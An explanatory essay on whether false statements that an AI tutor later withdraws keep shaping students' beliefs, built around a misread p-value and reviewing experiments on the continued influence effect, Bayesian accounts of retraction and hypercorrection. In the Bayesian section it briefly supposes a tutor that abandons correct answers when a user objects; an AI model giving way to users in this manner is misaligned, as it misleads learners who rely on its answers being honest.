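# Whether corrected AI errors keep shaping what learners believe

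## What a corrected error is and how its influence is measured

A corrected error is a false statement that someone has taken in and later learns was false. Psychologists have often found that such a statement keeps shaping people's reasoning after a clear correction, which they call the continued influence effect. Most of their evidence comes from adults who read short invented news reports. Students now also meet corrected errors when they use AI tutors, meaning chatbots or other AI systems that explain material, help them practise or mark their work. An AI tutor sometimes presents a false statement as fact (a hallucination) and withdraws it minutes or days later. Whether the statement still affects what the student believes depends on how memory and inference work, and finding out requires careful measurement.

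### A misread p-value

Suppose a statistics student reads about a trial in which a new drug beat an old one, with a p-value of 0.03. She asks an AI tutor what the number means, and the tutor says there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. The tutor later withdraws the statement.

The null hypothesis is the assumption from which a statistical test starts, usually that there is no effect. In this trial, it is that the new drug is no better than the old one. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Here, that means how often a result at least this extreme would turn up if the drug made no difference.

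Ron Wasserstein, executive director of the American Statistical Association, gives this example in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). Doctors match five pairs of similar patients and give one patient in each pair the new treatment. If the two treatments are equally good, each pair is like a coin toss, and the probability that the new treatment does better in all five is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. So p = 0.03 means that equally good treatments would produce this result about three times in a hundred.

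The tutor's answer reverses this. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) put that mistake first in their list of 25 misinterpretations in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They object that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so its result cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true. For example, a fair coin also has a 1-in-32 chance of landing heads five times in a row, but nobody who got five heads with a coin from their own pocket would be 97% sure that it was crooked, because crooked coins are rare.

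Suppose 1,000 drugs are each tested in a trial of five pairs, and 100 of them really are better and win any given pair four times in five. About 33 of those 100 will win all five pairs, as will about 28 of the 900 useless drugs. All of these trials end with p = 0.03, but the null hypothesis is true in roughly 46% of them. If half of the 1,000 drugs work, the figure drops to about 9%. The p-value is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself give the student the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2017) calculates that p = 0.05 corresponds to odds of only about 3 to 1 in favour of a real effect, not the 19 to 1 that the misreading suggests.

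By the time the tutor withdraws its statement, the student may have drawn further conclusions from it. If there is a 3% chance that the drug does nothing, she can conclude that "we are 97% sure the drug works". By the same rule, she can conclude that another trial with p = 0.40 leaves a 60% chance that its drug works. The tutor stated neither conclusion, but she reasoned correctly to both from its false premise.

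AI systems do make mistakes of this kind, though how often is a separate question. In January 2023 the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers asked ChatGPT about a p-value of 0.045 and published the chat on the blog Bayesian Spectacles as *Redefine Statistical Significance XX* (2023). ChatGPT left the words "or more extreme" out of its definition, a milder mistake than the one in the example, and corrected it only when Wagenmakers pointed it out at the very end. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes a cruder mistake, in which an AI data-analysis agent seemed to treat high p-values as strong significance. In *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025) tested GPT-4 and two Llama 3.1 models, all now old, on 26 common statistical misinterpretations. The models rejected 97% on average when the prompt supplied the statistical context, and 73% when it asked only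 whether the statement was true or false.

### Four things a correction can change

A correction may affect whether the student remembers that the tutor took something back, whether she rates the claim as false when she sees it again, whether she uses it when she reasons about a new trial, and how much she trusts the tutor. Researchers need a different question to measure each of these, and a correction can succeed on one and fail on another. *Enhancing misinformation correction* notes that some studies try to lower people's ratings of a claim's accuracy while others try to reduce its use in inference, so a "successful correction" can mean different things in different studies.

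A student can remember the correction, rate the claim as false and still reason from it. A true-or-false item repeats the claim, which helps the student recall that it was withdrawn. A question such as "Your aunt has this disease; how sure can she be that the new drug works?" contains no such reminder, so the student has to answer from whatever comes to mind.

Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) set out two explanations of what goes wrong at that point. The first is a failure of retrieval, in which a person remembers the false statement but not its correction. The second concerns the situation model, the connected mental picture of an event or topic from which a person draws inferences. The student's model links the small p-value to near-certainty, and near-certainty to a drug worth prescribing. A bare retraction, which says that the earlier information was wrong without replacing it, removes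 a link and leaves her with no idea what 0.03 does mean. She goes on using the old model because it is at least coherent. The p-value case has a further difficulty, since "97% sure" was her own conclusion and she may not notice that correcting the tutor's sentence also invalidates it.

Experimental data show a gap between remembering a correction and using it. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) gave people a report of a warehouse fire in 15 short messages. The sixth message blamed carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders, and for some readers the thirteenth withdrew this claim. When asked, a little over half of the participants reported the correction, but participants still referred to the paint and gas. In the 1994 laboratory experiment that the study was modelled on, 95% of the people who got a plain correction could recall it.

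How much readers trust a source can also differ from how much they infer from what it said. Connor Desai and Reimers describe an experiment by Green and Donahue in which readers learned that a report was inaccurate, either because its author had made it up or because of a mix-up. Readers thought less of the author who had lied than of the one who had made a mistake, but the story influenced their beliefs equally in both cases. A student could likewise lose trust in her AI tutor and still believe the 97% figure.

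### Three groups and a subtraction

Researchers measure the influence of a corrected error by comparing three groups of similar people. The uncorrected group (U) receives only the false statement. The corrected group (C) receives the statement and then the correction. The never-exposed group (N) does not receive the statement. All three groups then answer the same questions, and N's answers are the never-exposed baseline.

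Suppose each student answers ten questions about new trials, none of which repeats the tutor's claim. Her score is the number of answers that rely on the false reading, so a lower score is better. The group averages are U = 7, C = 4 and N = 2.

The false statement added U − N = 7 − 2 = 5 points. The correction removed U − C = 7 − 4 = 3 of them, a share of (U − C)/(U − N) = 3/5, or 60%. The remaining influence is C − N = 4 − 2 = 2 points.

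N is not zero because students misinterpret p-values even when no AI has misled them. In *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*, Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel (2022) asked 139 doctoral students, statisticians and epidemiologists what a significant result implies about the null hypothesis and its alternative, and 11.5% answered both questions correctly. In *Not a panacea*, Eisenhut, Wiemann and colleagues (2026) gave 121 medical students six false statements about each of three studies, including that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. On average the students accepted between 1.8 and 2.9 of the six, depending on the study and how much detail they saw, and those further into their degree did no better.

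Without the N group, nobody can say how much influence remains. Hold U at 7 and C at 4, and let the missing number vary:

| Never-exposed score (N) | Influence remaining (C − N) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | −1 | 150% |

A study with only U and C would show the same 3-point improvement in every row. In the bottom row, the corrected students reason better than students who never encountered the error. The percentage also becomes unstable when U and N are close, so the differences in points deserve at least as much attention.

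Some studies do leave N out. In *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation*, each participant read eight event reports, and the four without a retraction served as the baseline for the four with one. This shows how much a retraction lowers people's reliance on a claim, but it cannot separate leftover influence from what the same people would have guessed anyway. That matters less with fictional events. Connor Desai and Reimers reasonably argued in 2018 that they didn't need a group that never read about the paint or gas, because their scoring was so strict that nobody was likely to mention either unprompted. In effect they could take N to be close to zero, which a statistics teacher cannot do.

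Studies that include all three groups have mixed results. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, participants who had received no advance warning relied on a claim less if it was retracted than if it wasn't, but still far more than if they had never seen it. In *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025), people formed an impression of a fictitious man called John. One group read a damaging story about him that was retracted, another read the story without a retraction, and the third read a neutral story instead. The retracted story still influenced readers in one of the three experiments, but in the other two they discounted it completely.

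If the difference between C and N is not statistically significant in a small study, the corrected error may still have an influence of a point or two that the study failed to detect. Greenland and colleagues include the belief that a p-value above 0.05 shows there is no effect among the misinterpretations of p-values they describe.

In their later 2018 experiments, Connor Desai and Reimers added a group that read the correction but not the original claim, so the paint and gas cylinders appeared only in a message saying that the closet had been empty. These people blamed paint and gas about as often as people who had read both the claim and its correction. Some of C − N may therefore come from the correction naming the false idea, and not from a belief that persists after correction. A tutor that writes "p = 0.03 does not mean a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true" also repeats the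 false interpretation to the student.

### Open and closed questions

How the questions are asked can also change the result. The 2018 experiments used two kinds of question about the fire story. For open questions, such as what could have caused the explosions, participants typed a reply and a coder scored whether it blamed the paint or gas. For closed questions, participants divided ten points among four listed explanations, including the withdrawn cause.

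In the first pair of experiments, with 78 and 75 participants, a plain correction significantly reduced reliance on the withdrawn cause when the questions were open, but the reduction narrowly missed significance when they were closed. In the second pair, with 157 and 166 participants, reliance clearly fell when the questions were closed but not detectably when they were open. So neither format is consistently the stricter test. Connor Desai and Reimers think that a plain correction has a small effect on open answers in this scenario, and that the usual small samples will detect it only some of the time.

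Closed and open questions probably give different results. A closed question repeats the false claim among its options, which can make it feel familiar and therefore true. It also shows the alternatives, so a person who has half forgotten the correction may recognise the better answer. An open question does neither, but its answers are harder to score. If the student writes that the aunt "can be pretty confident", she may be using the false reading or just wording her answer loosely. Using both kinds of question, as Mickelberg and colleagues did, gives some protection against the weaknesses of each.

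### How a lesson differs from a news report

Readers of a warehouse story have no earlier opinion about what was in the closet, but students often have one about p-values, and a tutor's error can confirm something they already half believe. According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, correction may be about 60% less effective against real-world misinformation than against misinformation invented for an experiment. That review deals largely with topics such as COVID-19 and climate change, where people have a stake in their beliefs. Few students tie their identity to their beliefs about statistics, so the drop in effectiveness could well be smaller in a statistics class.

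The news-report experiments did not involve practice. A student may solve twenty exercises with the false rule before the tutor corrects it, and then twenty more with the right one. The timing of the test also differs. Participants in the 2018 experiments answered straight after reading, whereas an exam comes weeks later, when memory of the correction may have faded or further study may have replaced the error.

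Even the N group is harder to set up in a lesson than in a news report, where researchers swap the false message for a neutral one. Students who never see the error still need an explanation of the p-value. Without one, they may score worse than the corrected group only because they were taught less. A fair comparison gives them the correct explanation from the start.

The three views on what a tutor's errors do can be stated in terms of U, C and N. On the first, C stays above N because correction reduces false beliefs without eliminating them. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes this about debunking in general. On the second, students unlearn errors once someone corrects them, and the correction can even leave them better informed than if they had never been wrong, so C falls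 to N or below. On the third, the gap that matters most is U − N, because uncorrected errors do more harm than corrected ones.

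## The view that a retraction leaves some influence behind

If the tutor says only that its earlier claim about the p-value was wrong, many psychologists would expect the student to understand the retraction, remember it weeks later, and still give some answers that make sense only if the claim is true. Critics dispute how much influence remains, how often it does, and whether keeping some of the belief is a mistake.

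### The warehouse fire

The story of the paint and gas cylinders comes from an experiment that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published in 1988. Johnson and Seifert (1992) recount in *Memory and Discredited Information* that readers who received the correction still drew more conclusions involving the paint and gas than control readers, who had never heard of either. They did so whether the correction repeated the false claim or only alluded to it.

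Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, of the University of Michigan, wanted to know when readers drew those conclusions. A reader who hears about the paint might draw them in the several pages before the correction, then reject the claim about the paint but overlook what she had concluded from it. Psychologists at the time mostly saw the problem this way, as a failure to edit memory. But readers might also return to the discredited claim after the correction and draw new conclusions from it. Johnson and Seifert distinguished between these possibilities by changing where the correction appeared in the story. They published the full account in 1994 as *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, and later researchers have reused their story many times.

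Sixty-four undergraduates read a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire, one to a page, without turning back. For the control group, the fifth message said that a storage closet was empty. For everyone else, it said that the closet held oil paint and gas cylinders. One group read a correction on the next page, in message 6, and another read it in message 12. The students then wrote a summary from memory and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. After that, they answered ten questions about facts in the messages, ten that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions, and two about whether they had noticed a correction. The coder who scored the answers did not know which group each student was in.

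| Average number per student | Never told of the paint | Corrected on the next page | Corrected in message 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct references to the paint or gas | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Answers that fit careless storage | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Answers that fit other causes, such as the stored stationery | 5.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

Both corrected groups relied on the paint and gas far more than the control group did, and they did not differ reliably from each other. All the students who read the correction late could report it, as could 91% of those who read it immediately, and the pattern was the same without the few who could not. The experiment had no uncorrected group, so it cannot show how much of the false claim's influence the correction removed.

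The students who read the correction on the next page had almost no time to build on the false claim, and they read about the fire's explosions and toxic fumes only after the correction. Johnson and Seifert therefore concluded that people use discredited information to draw new conclusions. A reader who learns of an explosion looks for a cause, and the paint and gas supply one. Johnson and Seifert did not check directly whether these students had drawn any conclusions before turning the page, but it seems unlikely that they drew as many in that time as the other group did over six messages. If the same holds for lessons, withdrawing the p-value claim within seconds would not fully protect the student, because she may still use it next week to conclude that "we are 97% sure the drug works."

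Older research found a similar effect on people's beliefs about themselves. *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Connor Desai, 2018) describes an experiment, published in 1975, in which Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and told them how well they had done. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the scores at random, but participants' ratings of their own ability still followed those scores. This is closer to a lesson than a warehouse story is, since an AI tutor that marks work can also give a false score and then take it back.

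Anderson and colleagues found a likely reason in a study of a different belief. They showed people invented data linking a taste for risk to skill at firefighting, and later revealed that the data were fictitious. People kept much of the belief, and the causal arguments available to them accounted for about half of what remained. A student who has explained to herself why a small p-value must make a drug trustworthy still has her own argument after the tutor withdraws the claim.

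### How much remains on average

In *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, correction did not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation (r = –0.05, p = 0.045).

A correlation of zero would mean that corrected people answered, on average, just like people who had never met the false claim. With two equal groups, a correlation of magnitude 0.05 puts the averages about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. A randomly chosen corrected person would then rely on the false claim more than a randomly chosen never-exposed person about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if no influence remained. The evidence for even this small gap is not overwhelming, given Colquhoun's warning about p-values near 0.05.

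Judging by the test statistic that Johnson and Seifert report, corrected readers in the warehouse experiment exceeded the control group by roughly one standard deviation in references to paint and gas. That gap is about ten times the pooled figure, so people who know the continued influence effect only from this experiment, its most famous demonstration, will overestimate it.

Defenders of the view can reply that the average combines easy cases with hard ones. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when people had attributed the misinformation to a credible source, had met it several times, or were corrected after a delay. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, or came from the source of the misinformation itself. All three factors that weaken corrections apply to a student who trusts her AI tutor, uses the false rule in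 twenty exercises and learns of the mistake three days later. The average probably understates the influence that remains for her, though it may overstate it for a student whose tutor corrects itself in the next message.

### Incomplete models and failed retrieval

Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, call the two explanations of leftover influence the retrieval-failure account and the model-updating account, and note that both could be true.

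According to the retrieval-failure account, the false statement comes to mind automatically when something related turns up, while recalling the retraction takes deliberate effort and sometimes fails. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes the two memories as competing for activation. In support of this account, researchers have found more leftover influence when the false statement was more familiar and when people remembered the retraction less well.

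On the model-updating account, the problem arises earlier, while people are taking in the retraction. By then their situation model contains their own inferences, beliefs and feelings about the event as well as the claim, and revising all of this is hard. A bare retraction also leaves a gap that people find uncomfortable, so they revise the model only in part. Consistent with this account, claims that were central to the explanation of an event tend to leave more influence behind, and retractions that supply a different explanation tend to leave less, though often still some. Hey and colleagues trace the account to Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's 1988 paper, but Johnson and Seifert read that paper as neutral about the cause.

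The two accounts make different predictions for the statistics student. Three weeks after the tutor's retraction, she reads that a vitamin trial ended with p = 0.02. If her problem is retrieval, the small number reminds her of "a 2% chance that it does nothing", but nothing in the article reminds her of the retraction. She would correct herself at once if a friend asked whether the tutor had taken something back. If her problem is an unrevised model, the question would help much less. She would agree that 0.02 is not the chance that the vitamin is useless but would still feel almost certain that it works, because her picture of what a small p-value means has not changed.

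A teacher could test these two accounts by reminding half of a class about the retraction just before the questions. The reminder should bring C down close to N if the retrieval-failure account is right, but change C little if the model-updating account is right.

Johnson and Seifert's finding that nearly everyone remembered the correction is weaker evidence against retrieval failure than it seems, because their questionnaire asked about the correction last. A reader could have answered all ten inference questions without thinking of the correction and then recalled it when asked.

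### A direct test of the situation model

For more than thirty years, the evidence for the model-updating account was indirect, because researchers inferred what people's situation models contained from the answers they gave after reading. Hey and colleagues, at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, instead measured the models while people were still reading, in an experiment with 435 adults aged 18 to 32.

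The participants read a news report in eight paragraphs about a waterworks that had stopped drawing water from a river full of dead fish. In the third paragraph, a named reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for illegally dumping toxic waste. In the sixth, another reporter said that there was no evidence of this and that the company's factory met all standards. The researchers varied three things, which gave a 2 × 2 × 2 design with eight groups:

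- the credibility of the informant, who made the original claim: either a professional journalist with an example of accurate reporting behind him, or a blogger who had once spread misleading information
- the credibility of the retractor, who withdrew the claim, varied in the same way
- the timing of these descriptions: either just before each reporter's statement, or only after the participant had read it and answered questions about it

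Those questions measured the situation model. Participants answered nine questions about the causes and consequences of the shutdown, such as how risky the water would be to drink, right after the original claim and again right after the retraction. Raters who did not know the participant's group scored the answers to the seven open questions from –2 for strong disagreement with the original claim to +2 for strong agreement. In a trial run with 127 other people, the nine answers together correctly sorted everyone into those who had read the claim, those who had read the retraction and those who had read neither.

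After the report, participants judged sums and read *The Great Gatsby* until 45 minutes had passed. They then rated six statements that fitted the original claim, such as that the company should take responsibility.

The timing of the descriptions allowed a test between the two accounts. All participants had learned how credible both reporters were long before the final ratings. If people discount a claim by recalling what they know about its source when they judge it, credibility should have affected the ratings in every group, at least a little. If credibility instead shapes the situation model, it should have affected only the ratings of people who knew about it while they were building the model.

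Source credibility mattered only to people who read the descriptions of the sources first. For them, a credible informant strengthened the leftover belief and a credible retractor weakened it by about the same amount (standardised effects of 0.35 and –0.32). Among people who read the descriptions afterwards, the effects were 0.03 and –0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. Learning that the man who accused the company was an unreliable blogger made no detectable difference to people who had already read his accusation. Participants who did not yet know who was speaking also believed the claim about as strongly as those who knew that it came from a reputable journalist. A student who has no view on how far to trust her AI tutor may well start by treating it as a reliable source too.

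Hey and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of credibility's effect passed through the measured situation model. For people who read the descriptions first, the model fully accounted for the effect. When the informant was credible, they built the claim more firmly into the model, more of it survived the retraction, and they agreed with it more at the end. Whether or not they read the descriptions first, people whose model still contained the claim after the retraction relied on it more 45 minutes later.

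The effect of the retractor's credibility fits the model-updating account less well. Only –0.08 of the total effect of –0.32 passed through the updated situation model, and the remaining –0.24, about three quarters, bypassed it. Hey and colleagues suggest that participants separately remembered how trustworthy the retractor was and used that memory in their final ratings. That sounds much like retrieval, but they cannot explain why the informant's credibility showed no such direct effect.

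The researchers were also surprised that, among people who read the descriptions first, the model measured before the retraction predicted the final ratings about as strongly as the model measured after it. The retraction apparently created a revised version without erasing the old one, and people drew on both. This result agrees with an existing theory, the Knowledge Revision Components framework, in which people don't delete what they have learned, and old and new knowledge compete according to how thoroughly a person has worked through each. For the student, this would mean that even a good new understanding of p-values has to outcompete an old one that remains.

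The other surprise was that this link did not appear among people who read the descriptions afterwards. How firmly they had first accepted the claim did not predict how much of it survived the retraction. Hey and colleagues think that knowing the sources in advance may have helped people resolve the contradiction in a more orderly way, but this is a guess.

The researchers regard their results as strong support for the model-updating account, and the results do make a purely retrieval-based explanation hard to sustain. Some doubt remains, because people who read the descriptions afterwards may have forgotten them. The later check on whether they rated the reporters as intended can't rule this out, because it displayed the descriptions again. The mediation evidence is also limited, because the researchers assigned credibility at random but could only measure the situation models. A participant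 who dislikes drug companies might agree with the accusation at every stage for that reason alone. All eight groups read both the claim and its retraction, so there was no baseline group that never saw the claim. The experiment therefore explains why some people keep more of a withdrawn claim than others, but not how much the average person keeps.

### Cases where little or nothing remains

People often show no leftover influence after learning that something they believed was false, which suggests it is not a general feature of memory. Connor Desai's experiments produced it in some stories but not in others, and she concluded that researchers had based a general claim on a few scenarios that poorly resemble real life. She also found a flaw in the best-known scenario, the warehouse story. It mentions toxic fumes, oily smoke and intense heat, which burning paint and gas would explain well,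 so a reader who still suspects paint after the retraction may be responding to these clues and not to the withdrawn message. In a later experiment, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) used a new story with the same structure, about a van crash, and found much less leftover influence (*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*).

Impressions of people are the other difficult case for this view. Earlier research on them was as divided as Mickelberg and colleagues' three experiments on the fictitious John. Ecker and Rodricks told participants that a university student had slapped his girlfriend, then retracted the story, and the participants completely revised their opinion of him. Thorson found that a retracted allegation about a political donation still damaged a candidate, but only among voters who supported the other party. In another study,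 a patient's retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression still affected people's judgements of the patient.

Coherence might explain the difference. In a story about a fire, the false claim explains other facts, so removing it leaves a gap, whereas a list of things John has done is just as coherent with one item removed. Mickelberg and colleagues tested this by giving the false claim some support. Their participants read 27 statements about John, which in one experiment included an affair with his best friend's wife and, soon afterwards, a meeting with his own wife and a marriage therapist. Retracting the affair left the meeting without an obvious explanation. Even so, leftover influence appeared in only one of the three experiments.

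Coherence with readers' prior beliefs fits the earlier studies better. The donation story and the diagnosis both matched what some readers already thought about the other party or mental illness. Readers had no such expectation about the student who slapped his girlfriend. If this is right, the p-value claim belongs with the errors that are hard to correct, because many students half believe it before a tutor says it, and because it supports conclusions about every trial they later read.

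The experiments that found no remaining influence could also have missed a small one. Mickelberg and colleagues chose their first sample size to detect an effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2, four times as large as Walter and Tukachinsky's average. An experiment of that size would usually miss an effect as small as that average.

### When it is reasonable to keep some of the belief

Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, dispute researchers' usual view that any gap between C and N is an error of reasoning. They argue that a retraction is also testimony and can be wrong. Someone who hears a claim and then its denial has two conflicting reports to weigh, and she isn't obliged to simply accept the later one.

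Bayes' theorem shows how much of the belief she should keep. It multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the student starts with no idea whether the 3% reading of the p-value is right, so her odds are 1 to 1. She thinks her tutor would state the reading 90% of the time if it were right and 10% of the time if it were wrong. When the tutor states it, her odds become 0.9/0.1 = 9 to 1, so she should be 90% confident that the reading is right.

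Then the tutor withdraws the statement. How this should change her belief depends on how often she thinks the tutor withdraws wrong statements and how often it withdraws correct ones (false retractions).

| Chance that the tutor withdraws a wrong statement | Chance that it withdraws a right one | Odds after the withdrawal | Belief that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 9 × 20/60 = 3 to 1 | 75% |
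| 60% | 2% | 9 × 2/60 = 0.3 to 1 | 23% |

In the top row, she has seen the tutor back down from correct answers when a user objected, so its retraction is only weak evidence that the claim is false. Given what she knows, she is right to still be 75% confident in a claim she first thought 50% likely. In the bottom row, the tutor almost never abandons a right answer, so her confidence should fall well below 50%. It would return to exactly 50% if the tutor were nine times as likely to withdraw a wrong statement as a right one.

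If an unrelated expert, just as reliable as she first took the tutor to be, contradicts the claim without knowing what the tutor said, the odds become 9 × 0.1/0.9 = 1 to 1, and her belief returns to 50%. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, make the same point with a more elaborate model, in which people also revise their opinion of the sources. Keeping some of the belief is irrational only if the two reports are fully independent, and a retraction rarely is, because whoever issues it knows what the first report said.

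Madsen and colleagues tested the model on 101 people, who read short news reports containing a false claim and, three sentences later, its retraction. The retraction came either from the same source as the claim or from a different one. Beforehand, they estimated how reliable each source was and how likely it was to make a mistake. Under the model, these estimates implied that belief in the claim should stay above its starting level after the retraction, while trust in the sources should fall.

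Participants lowered their trust in sources that contradicted themselves or each other. They also showed the usual continued influence effect when they rated statements that followed from the false claim. But when Madsen and colleagues asked them directly how probable the claim was, their answer was lower than the model prescribed, and even lower than the starting level. Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen add that most individuals could not carry out the full calculation, although people on average accepted the assumptions behind it.

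This result weakens the Bayesian defence. If people kept relying on the claim because they had sensible doubts about the retraction, they should have given the claim a higher probability. Instead they called it improbable and went on reasoning from it.

Other findings suggest that people can handle doubtful evidence sensibly. Connor Desai describes a mock-trial experiment by Kassin and Sommers in which jurors heard a wiretap recording that the judge then ruled out. When the judge ruled it out as inaudible, jurors convicted about as often as people who had never heard it. When the judge ruled it out because the police had obtained it illegally, they convicted about twice as often. An illegal recording may still be accurate, so jurors who could not ignore it were at least responding to evidence that could be true. Greta Arancia Sanna and David Lagnado found in four experiments on misinformation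 and its retraction, summarised in the Usher Institute's *Belief updating in the face of misinformation*, that people revised their beliefs rationally, according to how reliable each source was.

Doubt about the retraction still can't explain every case. The preprint *To be continued* reports six experiments with 1,446 participants, who often relied on misinformation they recognised as misleading. Asked why, they said it was relevant and that it explained what had happened. They had not forgotten or disbelieved the retraction, which is a problem for both the retrieval-failure account and the Bayesian one. They used the false claim because they had no better explanation, as Johnson and Seifert suspected of their readers in 1992.

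The Bayesian argument also applies only to the extent that the student relies on someone's word. She has to take a report about a closet or a river on trust, but she can check the claim about p-values herself with the five coin tosses. Once she has done that, the tutor's record of false retractions no longer gives her a reason to keep the 3% reading.

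## The view that corrected errors are unlearned and can help learning

If the statistics student works through the coin tosses herself, she unlearns the tutor's false interpretation and learns what a p-value is. On the second view, corrected errors often end this way. Support for this view comes from psychologists who study learning, and their experiments resemble a lesson more than the warehouse fire study does. People answer questions, get some wrong, see the right answers and try again.

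### Errors made with confidence

Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001), in *Errors committed with high confidence are hypercorrected*, asked people general-knowledge questions. After each answer, participants rated their confidence in it and then saw the correct answer. Later they answered the same questions again. Strong memories usually interfere with competing memories more than weak ones do, so Butterfield and Metcalfe expected confident errors to be the hardest to correct. Instead, participants were most likely to correct the errors they had been surest of. Psychologists call this hypercorrection. Van Loon, Dunlosky and colleagues (2015) found that science texts that refute a misconception can also produce it.

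Researchers measure the effect with a statistic called gamma. They take all the pairs of errors in which a person later corrected one and not the other. From the share of pairs in which she had been more confident in the corrected error, they subtract the share in which she had been less confident in it. Gamma is 0 if confidence makes no difference and 1 if she always corrects the error she was more confident in. *Memory and truth* (Metcalfe and Eich, 2019) reports five experiments in which the average gamma on the first retest was between 0.26 and 0.39. A gamma of 0.3 means that she had been more confident in the corrected error in 65 pairs out of 100, so hypercorrection is a moderate tendency.

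Correcting an error does not necessarily erase it from memory. At the retest in the 2001 experiment, some participants came up with both their old error and the correct answer, and they nearly always endorsed the correct one. The old error was still in memory, as the theory of competing old and new knowledge predicts. These participants had an advantage over the readers of the warehouse story because the feedback gave them a correct answer to replace the wrong one.

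### Surprise and nearby knowledge

One explanation of hypercorrection is that people who are surprised to find a confident answer wrong pay closer attention to the right one. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006), in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence*, tested this by asking participants to listen for tones while reading the feedback. Participants missed more tones when the feedback corrected a confident error, presumably because they were concentrating on the correction.

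Another explanation is that people who make confident errors tend to know something about the subject already. Someone who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia has probably heard of Canberra, whereas someone who guesses wildly may know nothing about Australia. Metcalfe and Finn (2011), in *People's hypercorrection of high-confidence errors*, found that people who saw the answer to a confident error often claimed to have known it all along. This could have been hindsight, so the researchers then gave people a second guess before showing them the answer. People were more likely to pick the right answer from a list after a confident error than after an unconfident one.

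Carpenter and colleagues also found hypercorrection among students in an introductory horticulture course (*Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom*, 2018). Students who already knew more about the subject tended to be more confident in their errors and to correct them more effectively. The effect may therefore come partly from these students' greater knowledge, as well as from how people respond when they learn that a confident answer was wrong.

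Both explanations may be right, but they have different implications for a tutor's errors. A student who believes the 3% reading because her tutor stated it may be very surprised by the retraction. But her confidence came from the tutor, so it isn't evidence that she nearly knew the right definition.

### A week later, and in real courses

Corrections can fade. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*, retested some people at once and others a week later. After a week, people corrected fewer errors overall but still corrected confident errors more often than unconfident ones. When they failed to correct an error, they were more likely to repeat their wrong answer if they had given it with confidence. Psychologists call an error that reappears after correction a return error.

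These two findings are compatible. Suppose that a week after the feedback, people correctly answer 70 of every 100 questions they had got wrong with confidence, and 50 of every 100 they had got wrong by guessing. They repeat the old error on 20 of the 30 confident questions they still miss, but on only 15 of the 50 guessed ones, because they barely remember what they guessed. Confident errors would then be both easier to correct and more likely to return. If the statistics student forgets the right definition, she will probably go back to the 3% reading rather than invent a new one.

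Some errors return, but Lisa Fazio found in her dissertation, *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010), that confident errors people had corrected after feedback stayed corrected a week later. She also showed that the hypercorrection effect does not depend on trick questions, whose answers might be more memorable.

Nebel's *Confident and Wrong* summarises studies by Corral and Carpenter (2022) of hypercorrection in a university course. Students took a pretest on the course's concepts, rated their confidence and immediately saw the correct answer to each question. When they took the same test again, they were more likely to have learned the right answer after a confident error than after a guess. This advantage had disappeared on a test at the end of the course that included different questions.

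By then the students had spent a course learning the material, which may have helped them with the questions they had once guessed at. Corral and Carpenter therefore ran another study in which students answered the new questions right after the pretest, and the results were nearly identical to those at the end of the course. This suggests that hypercorrection disappears because the questions change, not because time passes. Nebel concludes, more hopefully, that corrected students can apply what they learned to new problems. Both conclusions can be true, since hypercorrection is only the difference between confident and unconfident errors, and students might do equally well on new questions after either kind. But a student who can now define a p-value may have no particular advantage in answering a relative's question about a drug.

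### Being wrong first compared with never being wrong

Studies of hypercorrection compare corrected errors with one another and have no never-exposed baseline, so they do not show that an error helps anyone. To show that C can fall below N, researchers have to compare people who made an error with people who only ever saw the right answer.

*Two Failures to Replicate the Derring Effect* describes a pretesting experiment in which some people guessed at an answer and were immediately shown the correct one, while others only read it. Those who guessed remembered the answer better later, even when the researchers counted only the wrong guesses.

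In *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration*, Wong (2023) found that students who deliberately made errors and corrected them were better at applying what they had learned to distant subjects than students who had elaborated on the material without errors or students who had spotted and corrected other people's errors. The comparison with correcting other people's errors matters most for AI tutors, since a hallucination is somebody else's error. However, the title of *Two Failures to Replicate the Derring Effect* suggests that the evidence for deliberate errors is disputed.

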